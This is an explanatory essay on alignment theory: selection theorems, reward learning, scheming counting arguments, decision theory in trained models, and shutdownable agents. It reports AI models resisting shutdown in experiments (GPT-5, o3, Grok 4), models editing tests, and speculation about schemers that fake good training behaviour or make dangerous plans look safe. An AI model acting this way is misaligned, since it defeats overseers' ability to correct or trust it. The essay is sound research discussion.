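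When the team repeated the retina experiment with switching goals, their networks came out tangled. This doesn't refute the effect, because they used a simpler rule for choosing parents than Kashtan and Alon did, and Clune and colleagues had found that switching goals did produce modularity in their simulations. But it exposed a gap in the argument. A tangled network might need an even smaller change than a modular one for one particular switch, and repeating that switch many times would select for the tangled network. The team proposed drawing each new goal from a large set with shared sub-problems and never using the same goal twice. They had not yet run this experiment or proved the theorem they hoped for.

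Nayebi's theorem about separate groups of tasks doesn't show that selection produces modular networks, because a tangled network can keep the information each group needs just as well as a modular one. The retina experiments suggest that whether a network becomes modular depends on something the theorem leaves out, such as a penalty on connections.

### Reward and learned goals

In reinforcement learning, training gives an agent a numerical reward for what it does. Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) disputes the common assumption that a capable agent trained this way will want reward. Turner counts an agent as a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably prefers reward to completing the task when it can have only one. For example, an agent trained to get pizza would have to prefer the reward signal to the pizza.

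Turner's argument depends on what reward does during training. In REINFORCE, one of the simplest methods, an agent in state $s$ takes action $a$ and receives reward $R$, and the training process changes the parameters $\theta$ by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha R\, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi(a \mid s),$$

where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability the agent gave to that action and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. Suppose an agent with a single parameter goes for the pizza with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, and $\theta$ starts at 0, which gives 50%. If it goes for the pizza and gets a reward of 1, then with $\alpha = 1$ the parameter rises to 0.5 and the probability to 62%. The reward determined the size of the change, but nothing in the agent represents reward. Nor can this rule directly strengthen an action the agent has never tried, such as seizing control of the reward signal.

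A note added in 2023 limits the essay to model-free methods of this type, including the widely used PPO. Critics reply that language models exploit flaws in how they are scored. That behaviour alone doesn't meet Turner's definition, because a model that edits a test may want the test to pass without caring about the reward. But a model that knows how training works could learn to aim at the reward itself, and that policy would score very well. The argument shows that training on reward doesn't automatically make an agent want it, but leaves open whether some trained agents will.

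*Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues a goal that coincided with the intended one only during training. Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated it in 2022 with CoinRun, a video game in which the agent had to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent often ran past it to the end. Training had rewarded reaching the coin and reaching the end equally, as with the red doors that Hubinger and colleagues imagined.

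More varied training can make this mistake less common, as it did when the researchers moved the coin in a small share of the training levels. But it helps much less against deceptive alignment, where a system behaves well only because it is being trained.

### Counting arguments

Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* examined this possibility. A *schemer* is a model that performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. A model whose goal is to fill the world with paperclips has a reason to scheme, and so does a model with almost any other goal on a large enough scale. Far more goals would therefore lead to good training performance through scheming than through an interest in the task itself. If training selected at random from all the goals that lead to good performance, it would almost certainly produce a schemer.

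Carlsmith doesn't rely on this strict version, since nobody has shown that training picks at random. He prefers a looser one, in which the number of such goals makes scheming worth taking seriously unless there is some reason training would not produce it. He put the probability of scheming at about 25% for goal-directed models that understand their situation and were trained with ordinary methods.

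Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in 2024 that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalise. Suppose a network must learn a yes-or-no rule for the 1,024 strings of ten binary digits, and is trained on 900 of them. There are $2^{124}$ ways to label the other 124 strings. All of them fit the training data, but nearly all get roughly half the new strings wrong. Yet trained networks often do well on new examples, which counting functions fails to predict because it ignores inductive bias.

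Evan Hubinger answered that we should count programs or parameter settings, giving more weight to simpler programs, and that this count correctly predicts generalisation. That seems right, but the argument then depends mainly on how much of the parameter space leads to schemers rather than on the number of possible goals, and Carlsmith's list of possible goals doesn't settle that. Belrose and Pope's objection therefore removes most of the support for the strict version and much of the support for the loose one, but it gives no positive reason to think that scheming is rare.

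### Measuring how much room a solution has

A theory of the selection process would need to describe how much of the parameter space each kind of solution takes up, and which kinds training can reach from its starting point. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory is the main candidate for the first part. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) explains the theory and adapts it for studying real networks.

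Suppose two solutions each have two parameters and zero loss, where *loss* is the error that training is meant to reduce. Changing the first solution's parameters by $w_1$ and $w_2$ raises the loss to $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, so both parameters must stay close to their original values to keep the loss low. Near the second solution, the loss is only $w_1^2$, and the other parameter can vary over a range of width 2 without affecting it. The region with loss below $\epsilon$ has area $\pi\epsilon$ around the first solution and $4\sqrt{\epsilon}$ around the second. The second area is about 127 times as large when $\epsilon$ is 0.0001, and more than 1,200 times as large when $\epsilon$ is a millionth.

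In general, the volume of parameter space with loss below $\epsilon$ shrinks roughly as $\epsilon^{\lambda}$. The exponent $\lambda$ is the *learning coefficient*, which is 1 for the first solution and ½ for the second. Twice $\lambda$ can be read as the number of parameters that effectively matter, which is 2 and 1 respectively.

The theory describes a Bayesian learner, which gives a probability to every setting of the parameters and updates it with each example. After $n$ examples, such a learner favours the type of solution with the lowest value of

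$$nL + \lambda \ln n,$$

where $L$ is the loss per example. Suppose one solution has a loss 0.001 lower than another, but its $\lambda$ is higher by 10. The learner prefers the simpler solution until it has seen about 117,000 examples, and after that it prefers the more accurate one.

Liam Carroll and colleagues reported a shift of this kind in 2025. They trained small transformers to solve linear regression problems, in which a model infers a linear rule from a few examples. When the training problems came from a moderately large set of rules, the networks first acquired a general method that would work for new rules, then replaced it with one specialised to the rules in the set. Estimates of the learning coefficient supported the explanation that the networks were giving up a simpler solution for a more accurate one. The solution a developer gets can therefore depend on when training stops,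 and the later one may generalise worse.

Bushnaq and colleagues also use the theory to argue that training should favour modular networks. If two parameters can each vary without affecting the loss and they don't interact, both can vary at once, and the region of zero loss is a plane. But if the loss is $w_1^2 w_2^2$, each can vary only while the other stays at zero, so the region is a cross and the effective number of parameters is 1 instead of 0. Free parameters in separate modules can't restrict each other in this way, so a modular network should, other things being equal, have more room to vary its parameters without affecting the loss.

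They present this as a heuristic argument. It leaves out the freedom in the connections between modules, and there might be so many more non-modular solutions that training usually finds one anyway. The skull also counts slightly against it, because gradient training found a tangled solution even though a tidy one existed in the same architecture.

Applying the theory to real networks raises further problems. The theory describes a Bayesian learner with unlimited data, whereas gradient training follows a single path and usually stops before reaching a minimum. The learning coefficient can also depend on the scale of loss at which it is measured. For a loss of $0.01w^2 + w^4$, it is about ¼ at losses well above 0.0001 and ½ at losses well below that. Bushnaq and colleagues say choosing the right scale is an open problem.

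The starting point can matter as well. Ding, Guo and colleagues studied networks that learn clock arithmetic, in which 9 plus 5 is 2 on a 12-hour clock. A network can do this by placing the numbers round a circle, either in order or in jumps of, say, five. Many such circles are faintly present before training begins. During training they compete for the network's limited capacity, and the few that survive are usually ones that were stronger at the start. Different circles can do the job equally well, so the amount of room each has would not explain which ones survive.

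Even so, the theory shows that the argument about scheming depends on how many effective parameters each kind of solution needs, as well as on how many solutions there are. Suppose there are a billion times as many scheming solutions as honest ones, all equally accurate, but each scheming solution needs two more effective parameters. That adds 1 to $\lambda$, so after a trillion examples a Bayesian learner gives each scheming solution a trillionth of the weight of an honest one, and all the scheming solutions together a thousandth of the weight of the honest ones. If the honest solutions needed the two extra parameters instead, scheming would be almost certain. Nobody knows which kind needs more. A schemer needs extra machinery to work out that it is in training and what its trainers want to see, but the goal that developers intend an honest model to have may be more complicated than a schemer's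 goal.

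## Which questions does the study of selected agents leave out?

A selection process scores agents only in the situations it contains, so results about the agents it produces don't show how an agent should act in situations that never affected its score. They also don't show which of two decision procedures is right when both score equally well. The earlier work on ideal agents tried to answer both questions. Researchers can still pursue part of that work by asking which decisions a given kind of training favours, and the clearest example is a puzzle from philosophy.

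### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem, named after the physicist William Newcomb, in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1 million or nothing. It can take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A highly accurate predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would one-box, and left it empty otherwise. The agent knows all this.

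*Evidential decision theory* treats the choice as evidence about what the predictor did. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, one-boxing has an expected payoff of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and two-boxing has an expected payoff of 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000, so the agent should one-box. *Causal decision theory* counts only what the choice causes. The choice can't change whether the million is in the box, so two-boxing always pays $1,000 more. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) recounts that both arguments seemed valid to Nozick, although they contradict each other.

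In both evidential and causal decision theory, an agent maximises expected utility, but the two theories differ on how to interpret the probability of an outcome "if the agent takes action $a$". An evidential theorist reads this as "given the news that the agent takes $a$", and a causal theorist reads it as "as a result of taking $a$". The two readings give the same number for a robot on a slippery floor when nobody has predicted its move, so training on such tasks can't favour either theory.

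### What learning favours

Selection can favour one answer to Newcomb's problem if an agent meets the problem many times and learns from its payoffs. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies *value-based* learners, which estimate how much reward each action brings and mostly take the action with the highest estimate. Such a learner's behaviour depends on what the predictor predicts.

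Suppose the transparent box holds $5 and the opaque box may hold $10. If the predictor predicts each individual act with 90% accuracy, one-boxing earns $9 on average and two-boxing earns $6. The payoff depends only on the act, so this is an ordinary learning problem, and the learner ends up one-boxing. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) reports that simple learners facing a version of the problem chose the action with the highest expected utility.

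Now suppose the predictor knows the agent's policy, here the probability $p$ that it will one-box, but not how the agent's random choice will turn out. The predictor fills the opaque box with probability $p$. One-boxing then earns $10p$ on average and two-boxing earns $10p + 5$. At every value of $p$, the learner finds that two-boxing pays $5 more, so it two-boxes more often and $p$ falls. But the average payoff of the whole policy is

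$$p \cdot 10p + (1-p)(10p+5) = 5 + 5p,$$

which falls as $p$ falls. An agent that started out nearly always one-boxing would learn its way from about $10 a round to about $5.

Bell and colleagues consider this second version more realistic for AI, because a program can randomise its actions while someone with its source code can still work out the probabilities. They give the example of self-driving cars. On any given day, careful driving may look better than aggressive driving, but other drivers cut the cars off once they know the cars are always careful.

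### Which policies can survive

Bell and colleagues prove that a value-based learner can settle only on a *ratifiable* policy, one where each action the agent takes has the highest expected reward given that it follows that policy. Two-boxing is the only ratifiable policy in the second version of Newcomb's problem. Always one-boxing is the best policy, but an agent following it would gain $5 each time it two-boxed instead.

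The theorem requires the learner to keep trying every action. If it stops exploring, the actions it still takes must be equally good, but an action it has abandoned could be better. A learner that stopped early could therefore keep one-boxing because it never learned how much two-boxing pays.

Bell and colleagues also show that some learners never settle. In a problem called Death in Damascus, Death has predicted whether the agent will be in Damascus or Aleppo and is waiting there. Whichever city the agent usually chooses, the other is safer, so the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A common type of learner takes whichever action currently looks best and explores less and less, so it never mixes evenly and can't converge. In experiments on a similar problem, learners that shift probability more gradually did settle if they shifted it slowly enough. But Bell and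 colleagues constructed a three-action problem in which such learners almost surely never settle.

Even when a learner settles on a policy, the theorem may not determine which one. Suppose an agent plays a game against an opponent that uses the same policy. Each gets 2 points if both choose A, 1 point if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. Always choosing A, always choosing B, and choosing A with probability 1/3 are all ratifiable.

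Linda Linsefors offered the paper as an example in the comments on *Selection Theorems*, and Wentworth replied that it was "definitely a selection theorem". Unlike most selection theorems, it describes the selection process, including how the learner explores. However, it does not cover reasoning. The learner that ends up two-boxing acts as a causal decision theorist would, but it has only compared two averages.

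### Why selection can't settle the dispute

By contrast, a process that scores whole policies keeps an agent that always one-boxes over one that always two-boxes, because the first earns $10 a round and the second $5. Bell and colleagues cite earlier proofs that learners which assign values to policies, instead of actions, converge to the policy with the highest evidential expected utility.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built an agent that compares policies this way. Their boxes held $1 and $10. With a predictor of accuracy $\alpha$, always one-boxing earns $10\alpha$ on average and always two-boxing earns $11 - 10\alpha$. One-boxing is therefore better when $\alpha$ is above 0.55, and the agent switched between the two policies there. The researchers had told the agent the payoffs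 and the predictor's accuracy, so the result shows what the procedure chooses, not what training would produce.

The two filters therefore favor opposite choices in the same puzzle. Deciding which choice is right would first require deciding which filter ought to count, and that is the original dispute. Causal and evidential theorists can both accept every figure above. The causal theorist can reply that one-boxers do well only because the predictor gives them fuller boxes, and that each of them still leaves money behind. The evidential theorist can reply that a procedure is bad if it halves its user's income.

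A filter also can't separate procedures that lead to the same act. In Newcomb's problem, an agent might one-box because it treats its choice as evidence, because it compares whole policies, or out of habit. Aryal and colleagues argue that the evidential agent one-boxes for the wrong reason and can go wrong in similar problems, but in Newcomb's problem it scores as high as the other agents that one-box.

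Adding another problem can separate some of these procedures. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver will rescue a stranded traveller only if the driver predicts that the traveller will pay on reaching town. Once in town, a causal theorist won't pay. Neither will an evidential theorist, because the rescue has already happened and paying is no longer evidence of it. *Functional decision theory* recommends paying, because it treats a choice as fixing the output of a procedure wherever that procedure runs, including in the driver's prediction. A commenter on *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* expects that varying a network's weights and keeping the high scorers would produce agents that pay. But some procedures will tie on any finite set of problems, and the score gives no reason to prefer one of them to another.

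### How language models reason about copies of themselves

AI systems can easily face a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of themselves, a problem closely related to Newcomb's. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine language models how similar the other player was to them, from 0% to 100%. When the researchers didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. As the stated similarity rose, six models moved from always defecting to always cooperating, which they first did at scores between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of trials at 80% similarity but in none at 100%.

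The models' written reasoning mostly concerned their own payoff and seldom the welfare of both players, which fits an evidential argument better than kindness. But some models cooperated even when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable, and two responded to scores that were random noise. An agent applying evidential decision theory carefully would need a reason to think the score was informative.

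The Kimi experiment tested whether training can change such views. The researchers trained Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on dilemmas against copies of itself. Mutual cooperation gave each player 1 point and mutual defection gave 0. If only one player defected, it got 2 points and the other lost 1. Training scored each answer against the other 15 in its group and reinforced those above the group's average. If 12 of the 16 cooperate, each cooperator meets 11 cooperators and 4 defectors and averages 0.47 points, while each defector meets 12 cooperators and 3 defectors and averages 1.6. Training therefore reinforces defection, although a group of cooperators would score higher than a group of defectors.

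After 70 steps of this training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name causal decision theory when asked directly which theory is correct. By one commenter's figures, its average reward had fallen from 0.95 to 0.001. Commenters disagreed about whether the method was broken or this was the expected result. Several cited Bell and colleagues' theorem. The theorem doesn't cover the policy-gradient methods developers use for language models, but these commenters argued that the same logic applies to them. One remedy would be to reward the group's total, which favours cooperation.

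The experiment also used DTBench, a set of questions about such problems. According to Epoch AI, 407 of them test whether a model understands the theories and have objectively correct answers, while another 130 ask about its attitudes and have no correct answers. After training, 24 of Kimi's attitude answers moved from the evidential side to the causal side and 2 moved the other way. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that Claude Fable 5 gets 98% of the questions with correct answers right. A developer can train a model towards those answers, but on the attitude questions someone has to choose which attitudes to train towards.

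Kundu and colleagues cite a finding by Anthropic that more capable models have attitudes more favourable to evidential decision theory. Kimi's training produced the opposite result. Perhaps developers do little training that favours defection, or perhaps models' views come mainly from text. Nobody has established the cause, and until someone does, Bell and colleagues' theorem cannot reliably predict what a commercial model will say about Newcomb's problem.

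Behaviour outside training is even harder to predict. Mallen argues in *Alex Mallen's Shortform* that a model which cares only about reward in the current episode will probably generalise to causal decision theory, because training would remove any willingness to give up that reward for other episodes. A reader on the Redwood Research blog objected that a model might follow functional decision theory all along. It could notice that its actions are evidence about its surroundings once it is in use but not during training, and behave differently in each. Both models would earn the same reward in training.

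The decision theory of whoever scores an agent can matter too. Oesterheld (2019) studied agents that seek a high score from an overseer who calculates the expected utility of their actions. Both the agent's decision theory and the overseer's then guide the agent, and which of them describes its behaviour depends on the situation.

### Choices that happen only once

Selection needs repetition, but the repetition can be across a population rather than within one life. For example, selection can produce a fear of heights because many animals live near cliffs, even though each animal can die in a fall only once. Selection can't directly shape the response to a choice that the whole population faces only once, such as the first decision to give an AI system control that people can't take back.

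Learning theory has a similar limit. *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (2008) identifies the main difficulty as traps, which are mistakes that permanently lower what the agent can achieve. It proves that a single policy can eventually do as well as possible in every environment of a large class, provided the agent can still reach the best long-run result whatever it has done so far. A decision theory doesn't require that mistakes be recoverable, since it is supposed to recommend an action the first time the agent faces a choice.

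### Trusting a successor

An agent that builds a more capable successor has to decide whether to trust it before it has a track record. Selection can favour lineages that build good successors, and a long run of successes is some evidence about the next one. But the earlier successors were tested only on the problems of their own time, and an agent usually builds a better one to do things that none of them could do. The MIRI researchers wanted an argument that the agent itself could use in advance.

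In Newcomb's problem, a causal decision theorist that could rewrite its own program before the predictor examined it would turn itself into a one-boxer, because doing so would cause the predictor to put the million in the box. If the predictor had already examined it, it would have no such reason to change. Its ideal successor would therefore follow a mixture of causal and evidential decision theory, depending on when each prediction was made. An observer who saw only that the successor scored well could not recover this reasoning.

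### Guarantees for the worst case

Selection usually acts on typical performance, so it can remove the agents that are safest in rare disasters. Aryal and colleagues' experiments show how this can happen. Their agent uses *infra-Bayesianism*, a theory Vanessa Kosoy helped develop for her learning-theoretic agenda. When the agent has no basis for assigning probabilities to several possible worlds, it chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across them.

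One experiment compared the cautious agent with an ordinary Bayesian agent, which weighs possible worlds by how likely it believes they are. Each agent repeatedly chose between two levers, one of which gave a reward more often. In "risky" worlds, the better lever also carried a small chance of a catastrophic loss of 1,000 points. When 99% of worlds were risky but the Bayesian agent started out believing that only 1% were, it suffered a catastrophe in 65% of runs, compared with 4% for the cautious agent. With correct beliefs, the Bayesian agent did exactly as well as the cautious one.

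When only 1% of worlds were risky and the Bayesian agent's prior matched that rate, its median regret was 0.4 points, compared with 39.6 for the cautious agent. A process that kept the agents with the best typical scores in those worlds would discard the cautious agent, and no problem would be visible until the worlds changed.

One could instead select systems by their worst score, but only across the situations tested. If a system fails in one situation in 10,000, a tester who tries 1,000 at random has about a 90% chance of seeing no failure. A guarantee about untested situations therefore has to come from an argument about how the system works.

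### An agent that is part of its world

Altair deliberately left embedded agency out of *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, partly because it seems substantially harder to study, and left open whether later work could extend to it. In the paper's setting, the environment can respond only to a policy's actions, so it can't contain a predictor that reads the policy itself. The 2025 world-model theorem has the same restriction, because its transition probabilities depend only on the state and the action.

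Some of what Altair set aside might still become a question about selection. In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) consider environments that simulate the agent and respond to what it would have done. They argue that an agent can do well on average across many such environments only if it reflects on itself. This claim has the form of a selection theorem, but they argue for it without proving it.

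### Were these the problems that mattered?

In a review of *Selection Theorems*, DragonGod argues both for and against the older questions. DragonGod thinks work on the foundations of agency engages most directly with the hard problems of alignment, but worries that researchers might build ever more abstract theories that don't describe the systems people actually make.

The favourable view is strongest for very capable systems, which are the most likely to design successors, face irreversible decisions, and meet situations unlike any in their training. A record of good scores is therefore least informative about them. The critical view is that the theory was about agents nobody was going to build. No developer writes a decision theory into a language model, and a perfect reasoner's solution to Newcomb's problem may have little bearing on a network whose answer changes with the wording of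 the question.

These questions have become more relevant in practice. Kundu and colleagues note that reasoning about one's own copies long seemed a philosophical curiosity, because people and firms rarely face exact copies of themselves. AI agents often do, since many of them run on the same model. Developers have begun to check how their models handle such cases, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 lists a decision theory evaluation among its alignment tests. The proposed answers are still far from practical use. Aryal and colleagues' agent, which they present as the first working implementation of infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning, handles only problems with a few possible outcomes and no sequence of steps to plan.

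## Can a theory of what selection produces guide what to build?

In *Selection Theorems*, Wentworth wrote that good enough theorems would solve most of the hardest parts of alignment. Shah asked how. He could imagine a theorem showing that training produces aligned systems by default, but he did not see how theorems would lead to a solution if training doesn't do this. Wentworth replied that theorems could establish what kind of thing human values are, and that researchers could use them to work out what to look for inside a trained system that might have formed its own goals. Five years later, the theorems have led to several designs and safety checks, but each depends on an unproven step.

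### Learning what people value

Wentworth expected this to be the most important use. A program that learns someone's values from their choices needs assumptions about how the two are connected. A person who loses a chess game may have wanted to lose or may have missed the best move, and the moves fit both explanations.

The program can make wrong predictions if it assumes a utility function. If someone neither prefers one of two pizzas nor considers them equally good, the program will score the pizzas as equal and wrongly predict that a ten-cent discount will settle the choice. A theorem about which kinds of preferences evolution produces might justify having the program fit a model of a committee with vetoes instead.

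Charlie Steiner, a reader of the post, thought designers would choose a model of people based on what they wanted to do with it. Wentworth replied that the person or system might not fit the chosen form. For example, if a train will arrive at either 9:00 or 11:00 with equal probability, the average arrival time is 10:00, when no train will arrive. Steiner also noted that if someone labels some of a program's parameters "world model" and others "preferences", then trains them together only to reduce error, the parameters may not end up matching their labels.

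The weakest step is the one from evolution to a particular person's values. People learn most of their specific goals during their lives, so a theorem about natural selection might describe the wrong process. The theorem would also give only the form of human values, so the program would still have to learn what each person wants.

### Choosing tasks that don't require planning

An agent with only immediate goals can be optimal without a world model. A developer who doesn't want a system to plan ahead might therefore train it only on goals it can reach in one step. For instance, the developer could score a warehouse sorting arm as soon as it drops each item into a bin, so that the score doesn't depend on the state of the warehouse an hour later.

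But the proof shows only that such an agent doesn't need a model, and training may produce one anyway. Leela's chess network chooses one move at a time but learned to look ahead, probably because its training targets came from a search program. The sorting arm could learn to look ahead too if engineers used a planner to decide which bin was correct. So they have to check what the score depends on as well as when it arrives.

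Limits on the machine itself are more dependable. Yamin and colleagues' network without memory could not have learned to keep track of whether someone had swapped the controls, however long it trained. But lacking memory also meant that it reached its goal far less often than the networks with memory. An agent might still get around such a limit by leaving marks in its surroundings.

### Telling interpretability researchers what to look for

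In 2022 Wentworth suggested how engineers might change a trained system's goal without retraining the rest of it. If they found a search process inside the system that takes its goal as an input, they could find where the system stores that goal and replace it with a better one.

This requires a search process that is separate from its goal, and a way to express the new goal in the system's own terms. The Sokoban network probably doesn't qualify, because the rules it uses to connect boxes to targets are spread through its weights. Giving it an unrelated goal, such as keeping the boxes apart, would take more than one edit.

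The method's main weakness is that it needs a theorem nobody has. Existing theorems constrain an agent's behaviour or the information it carries, so researchers still have to guess how a network organises that information. A wrong guess can make a structure seem absent, as it did when researchers used linear probes to look for black and white discs in the Othello network. In its summary of the *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI lists interpretations that assume the wrong structure as one shortcoming of current methods.

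The theorems about information could still help researchers test their probes. If an agent wins bets that it could win only by knowing how often a door opens, that information must be somewhere in the agent, and a probe that doesn't find it has missed it. Researchers could try a probe on ten such agents and count its failures. If it missed the information in three of them, they would know not to rely heavily on a negative result from a new system.

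### Checking plans against an extracted model

Richens and colleagues suggest a more direct use for their theorem. Several safety proposals, including one by David Dalrymple and colleagues in 2024, need an accurate model of the world to check an agent's plan before it acts. Others would avoid agents altogether. In 2025 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed building systems that predict without acting, which are essentially world models.

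These proposals face the problem that AI agents may become competent in environments that people can't yet model. Richens and colleagues answer that people could extract a model of the environment from the agent. They expect safety problems to become more important as agents get better at long sequences of goals, and the extracted model would also become more accurate as this happens.

The number of queries is a serious obstacle. The procedure needs about seven for each transition probability, and the number of probabilities grows with the square of the number of states. This is manageable with 20 states and 5 actions. But if the state consists of 20 yes-or-no facts, such as whether each door in a building is open, there are more than a million states, and the procedure needs about 38 trillion queries, still with 5 actions. Each additional fact quadruples the number of queries.

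Knowing more about the environment can greatly reduce the number of queries needed. If the next value of each fact depends only on the action and three of the current facts, each fact has 40 cases, which makes 800 probabilities in all. About 5,600 queries would be enough if the observer already knew which facts affect which.

Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, study another way to simplify a world model, for testing agents in simulation. A simulation for a robot doesn't need quantum physics or places the robot can't reach. It only has to produce the right outcomes for each series of actions, so that the robot couldn't tell it from the real world. Rosas and colleagues find a trade-off between efficiency and interpretability. Some of their more compact models use quasi-probabilities, which add up to one like ordinary probabilities but can be negative. Such a model can predict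 correctly, but a person checking a plan can't read its numbers as the chances of real situations.

A model simplified to what affects the robot can also leave out what matters to people. If the robot has no microphone, a model of everything it can detect won't include the noise that wakes the neighbours, so someone has to add it deliberately.

A checker also needs the model to cover rare disasters, but the extraction procedure can record them as impossible. If bridges each have a 1% chance of collapsing and the procedure records that chance as zero, a plan to cross 100 of them would pass the check, even though the chance of at least one collapse is 63%.

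The most fragile assumption is that the agent answers the bets as well as it can. If training rewards an agent for getting its plans approved, it may favour answers that make dangerous plans look safe. The agent would then fail the theorem's condition, but a tester who didn't already know the true probabilities might not notice.

### Training agents to accept shutdown

A theorem that predicts a problem can also help designers, because they can look for one of its assumptions to violate. DragonGod's example is corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, which seems to conflict with maximising expected utility. DragonGod calls this conflict an impossibility result but adds that the researcher Jessica Taylor considers it more an intuition than a theorem.

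Thornley has made the problem more precise for shutdown. He wants agents that shut down when someone presses a button, don't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, explains Thornley's theorem about why this is difficult. Suppose there is a 0.5 probability that someone will press the button, and the agent can lower this probability to 0.1 or raise it to 0.9. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent's preferences are transitive, that it plans by reasoning backwards, and that it doesn't mind tampering with the button as such. Such an agent will lower the probability if it prefers what it expects to get by continuing, and raise the probability if it prefers what it expects to get by shutting down.

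The theorem doesn't apply if the agent has no preference between the two. Thornley therefore proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is everything that happens until shutdown. For example, a coin-collecting robot would prefer three coins to two in a five-minute run, but would have no preference between three coins in five minutes and a hundred in an hour. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* argues that preferences between trajectories of the same length make the agent useful, while the lack of preference between different lengths means it won't spend resources to change how long it runs. Indifference between different lengths would not be enough, because one extra coin would then give the agent a reason to resist shutdown.

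Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, designed a reward for this and tested it on simple agents in small grid worlds. An agent plays the same game several times and chooses how long each run lasts. It gets more reward for collecting a larger share of the coins available in a run of that length, but less each time it repeats a length. It therefore scores best by varying the length and collecting as many coins as it can in each run.

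The researchers measure *neutrality* by the entropy of the lengths the agent chooses, and *usefulness* by the average share of available coins it collects. Suppose the agent can collect at most one coin in a short run and three in a long one. An agent that chooses each length half the time and always collects the maximum has a usefulness of 1 and a neutrality of one bit, the highest possible values. An ordinary agent that always chooses the long run also has a usefulness of 1, but a neutrality of zero. It averages three coins per run, while the neutral agent averages two.

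In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the experiments to deep reinforcement learning and language models. Their agents came close to the highest scores on both measures in the grid worlds. They also gave four language models a new kind of test, in which the models could give something up to influence when shutdown occurred. According to the summary post *Towards shutdownable agents*, the share of answers in which the models influenced shutdown was 5 to 20 percentage points lower than for models trained with a conventional reward. The difference was 17 to 27 points when there was little to gain from influencing shutdown. These results suggest that the training carries over to unfamiliar situations, but a difference of 5 points is far from a guarantee.

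Thorstad objects that the method reduces performance too much. If the long run offered 99 coins instead of three, the neutral agent would still choose the short run half the time and average only 50. With two possible lengths, it loses at most half of what an ordinary agent would collect, but with ten it could lose up to nine-tenths. Cullen and colleagues accept that the average number of coins collected is closer to the everyday meaning of usefulness than their own measure.

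Some of this loss is deliberate, since the aim is to stop agents from extending their runs. But it could also affect harmless behaviour. A robot that could work three more hours by recharging its battery might recharge only half the time, unless its designers found a way to distinguish a flat battery from an ordered shutdown.

Thorstad also questions whether the theorem shows that such a drastic measure is necessary. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when asked. An agent might likewise prefer to continue, then prefer to stop once someone asks it to. The request is evidence that continuing could be disastrous, and an agent that cares about people's wishes has a further reason to comply. This is a fair objection to the theorem as an argument that disaster is likely, but it is less persuasive against the proposal, which is meant to work even if developers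 fail to make an agent care about people's wishes.

Thorstad describes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who warned 13 language models that their next request for a maths problem would trigger shutdown. The three most capable models, GPT-5, o3 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown and kept solving problems 88% to 95% of the time. When they were instructed to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In later tests by a Google DeepMind team, clearer instructions eliminated the resistance in three leading models. These models date from 2025, and none of the tasks could cause serious harm, so the results are weak evidence of how a more capable system with strong reasons to continue would behave.

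The theory of selection implies a problem for the proposal. A neutral agent collects fewer coins, so any later training that rewards the total number of coins will favour longer runs and may remove the neutrality. Petersen's proof that an agent can keep incomplete preferences concerns the agent's own choices, so it does not show that those preferences would survive retraining.

### Describing agents to design a safe one

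Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda keeps both questions. It describes agents, including people, in order to prove guarantees about an agent that someone could design.

In 2019 Kosoy proved such a guarantee for environments with traps, where a mistake can do permanent damage. Her agent can let an adviser make some of its decisions. If the adviser never falls into a trap and has some chance of choosing the best action, the agent's regret falls towards zero as it plans over longer periods. A descriptive claim about the adviser, who might be a human expert, therefore supports a guarantee for a particular algorithm. The proof covers only finite environments and a finite number of hypotheses about them.

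Another part of the agenda aims to recognise goals, so that an AI system could identify what its user wants. Roughly, a candidate goal scores higher if fewer random policies would achieve it as well as the observed one does, and lower if it takes longer to describe. Suppose one policy in $2^{30}$ gets out of a maze as reliably as an observed robot, and the goal "reach the exit" takes 10 bits to describe. That goal scores 30 − 10 = 20. Shah's recipe instead gives the robot the goal of making exactly the moves it makes. If only one policy in $2^{100}$ matches those moves, but listing them takes 100 bits, this goal scores 100 − 100 = 0.

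This is a good answer to the problem that any behaviour fits some utility function, although no program can find the shortest description of every goal. The agenda's larger difficulty is that its algorithms differ from the networks that companies train. A guarantee for one algorithm doesn't apply to another just because the two behave similarly in tests.

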